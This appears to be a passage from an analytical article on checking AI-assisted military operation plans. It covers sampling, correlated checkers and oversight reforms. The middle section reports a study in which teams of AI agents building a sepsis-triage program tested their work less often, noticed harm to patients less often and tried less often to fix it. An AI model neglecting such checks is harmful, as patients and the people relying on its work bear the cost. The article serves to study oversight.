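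When a commander sets a deadline and the number of options she wants, she also limits how carefully the staff can check each one. If she knows she has two reviewers, she can work out that splitting 40 options between them for 20 minutes leaves one minute per option.

### Checking by risk or by sample

Nobody can confirm every entry at the source when a plan has hundreds of them. One solution is to check a random sample. If a plan has 200 entries and six are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 47 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only one entry is wrong, the chance is 10 percent.

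A sample is better for estimating how reliable the data are. If a reviewer checks 60 random entries and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent. But 5 percent of 200 entries is ten errors, and one of them could be in the entry for the bridge.

The alternative is to check the entries where a mistake would do the most harm or be hardest to reverse. This directs the effort better, but somebody has to identify those entries first. In the target database, the building in Minab looked like an ordinary military site, so a rule to re-check everything marked as a school would have missed it. A rule to re-check any building whose record was more than a year old would have included it, along with many others.

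A staff can combine the two methods by checking all the dangerous or outdated entries and a small random sample of the rest. If reviewers find serious errors in the sample, the rule for choosing dangerous entries needs improvement. Reviewers will also learn what the rule covers and may become less careful about everything else, which is another reason to keep the sample random.

### Using a second AI as the reviewer

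A staff short of people might have one AI tool check another's plans, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that adding agents can make checking worse.

In one task, AI agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that all ran on the same model.

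The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points with two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable ones. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and their connection with checking was weaker.

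Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, every team used a single model, and none of the tasks was military. The experiment therefore does not show how well a different company's model would check a finished operation plan. But it is a warning for designs like Thunderforge's, which divide the review among several agents. Each agent could do its part well while none checked whether the parts worked together.

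A second checker adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 flawed plans reach a checker that catches 70 of them. If a second checker catches 70 percent of the remaining 30, nine get through, but if it misses all the plans the first one missed, all 30 get through.

Changing the model removes only some of the errors the models share. Two models from different companies may not invent the same military unit, but they will both accept an outdated weight limit if they read it from the same database. Such shared sources may become more common. Stanley described the Pentagon's War Data Platform as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

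A staff can measure how independent two checkers are by planting known errors in practice plans and counting how many both miss. Some of these errors should be in the database, because a test with only drafting mistakes would make two programs that share a database look more independent than they are.

### Reform proposals and the cost of delay

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has called for responsible-AI officers and records of AI incidents. Such an officer could play a role like that of the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, although the safety lead was an AI agent, and AI agents are a poor guide to how majors and colonels behave. The safety lead could change anyone's work. An officer who could only give advice might make matters worse, because other staff could assume that checking was no longer their job.

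The case for incident records is stronger, because commanders have almost no error rates for the planning tools they use and records could begin to supply them. The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository that includes near misses, which matter because they happen more often than disasters and the reviewers involved are usually still available to explain what they saw. People will report near misses only if doing so does not damage their careers. Secrecy could also hide one command's mistakes from another, as happened within Central Command after Minab.

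New duties also require staff. The Senate committee would give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the rules the Pentagon has removed were long overdue to go, but argue that it has not built the capacity that should replace them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law, and required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry think this haste could defeat its own purpose, because operators bypass tools they don't trust, and they have little reason to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied. The first weeks of the 1990 deployment support this argument.

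Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, though the wide range is still a good reason to test each model on the job it will do. They also write that Trump's memorandum made no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding for it. They are right about the funding, but the memorandum did divide responsibility among particular officials, who were assigned to write test methods and a strategy for managing AI risk.

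Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing doubted that human approval was enough. The time budget is one reason to agree with them, because an officer with 30 seconds for each option can approve or reject it but cannot find out whether its data are out of date.

Officials reply that speed is the purpose of these systems. Stanley said the question about AI-enabled warfare was now how to extend it to more than three million users, no longer whether it worked. He did not describe how people reviewed its output. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He thought the hard part would be loosening the controls promptly as the technology improved.

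Slow review can lead to deaths. A medical evacuation that leaves 20 minutes late may arrive after a patient has died, and a missile launcher may fire while staff are still checking the plan to strike it. But review can also prevent deaths. Suppose that 3 percent of evacuation plans contain a flaw that would kill 20 people, and that a 20-minute review catches 70 percent of those flaws. The review then saves an average of 0.42 lives per plan (0.03 × 0.7 × 20). It is worth doing unless the delay causes more deaths than that on average, or about 1.3 per hour of delay.

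Nobody has published real figures for such a calculation, but it explains why the same review can be too slow for one decision and too hasty for another. When a missile is in the air, even a minute's delay may be too long. For a fixed building that has been on a staff's target list for years, another day of review usually does little harm. Staffs also write most operation plans well before anyone needs them, so they can check the slow-changing facts in peacetime and save the last 20 minutes for whatever has changed since.
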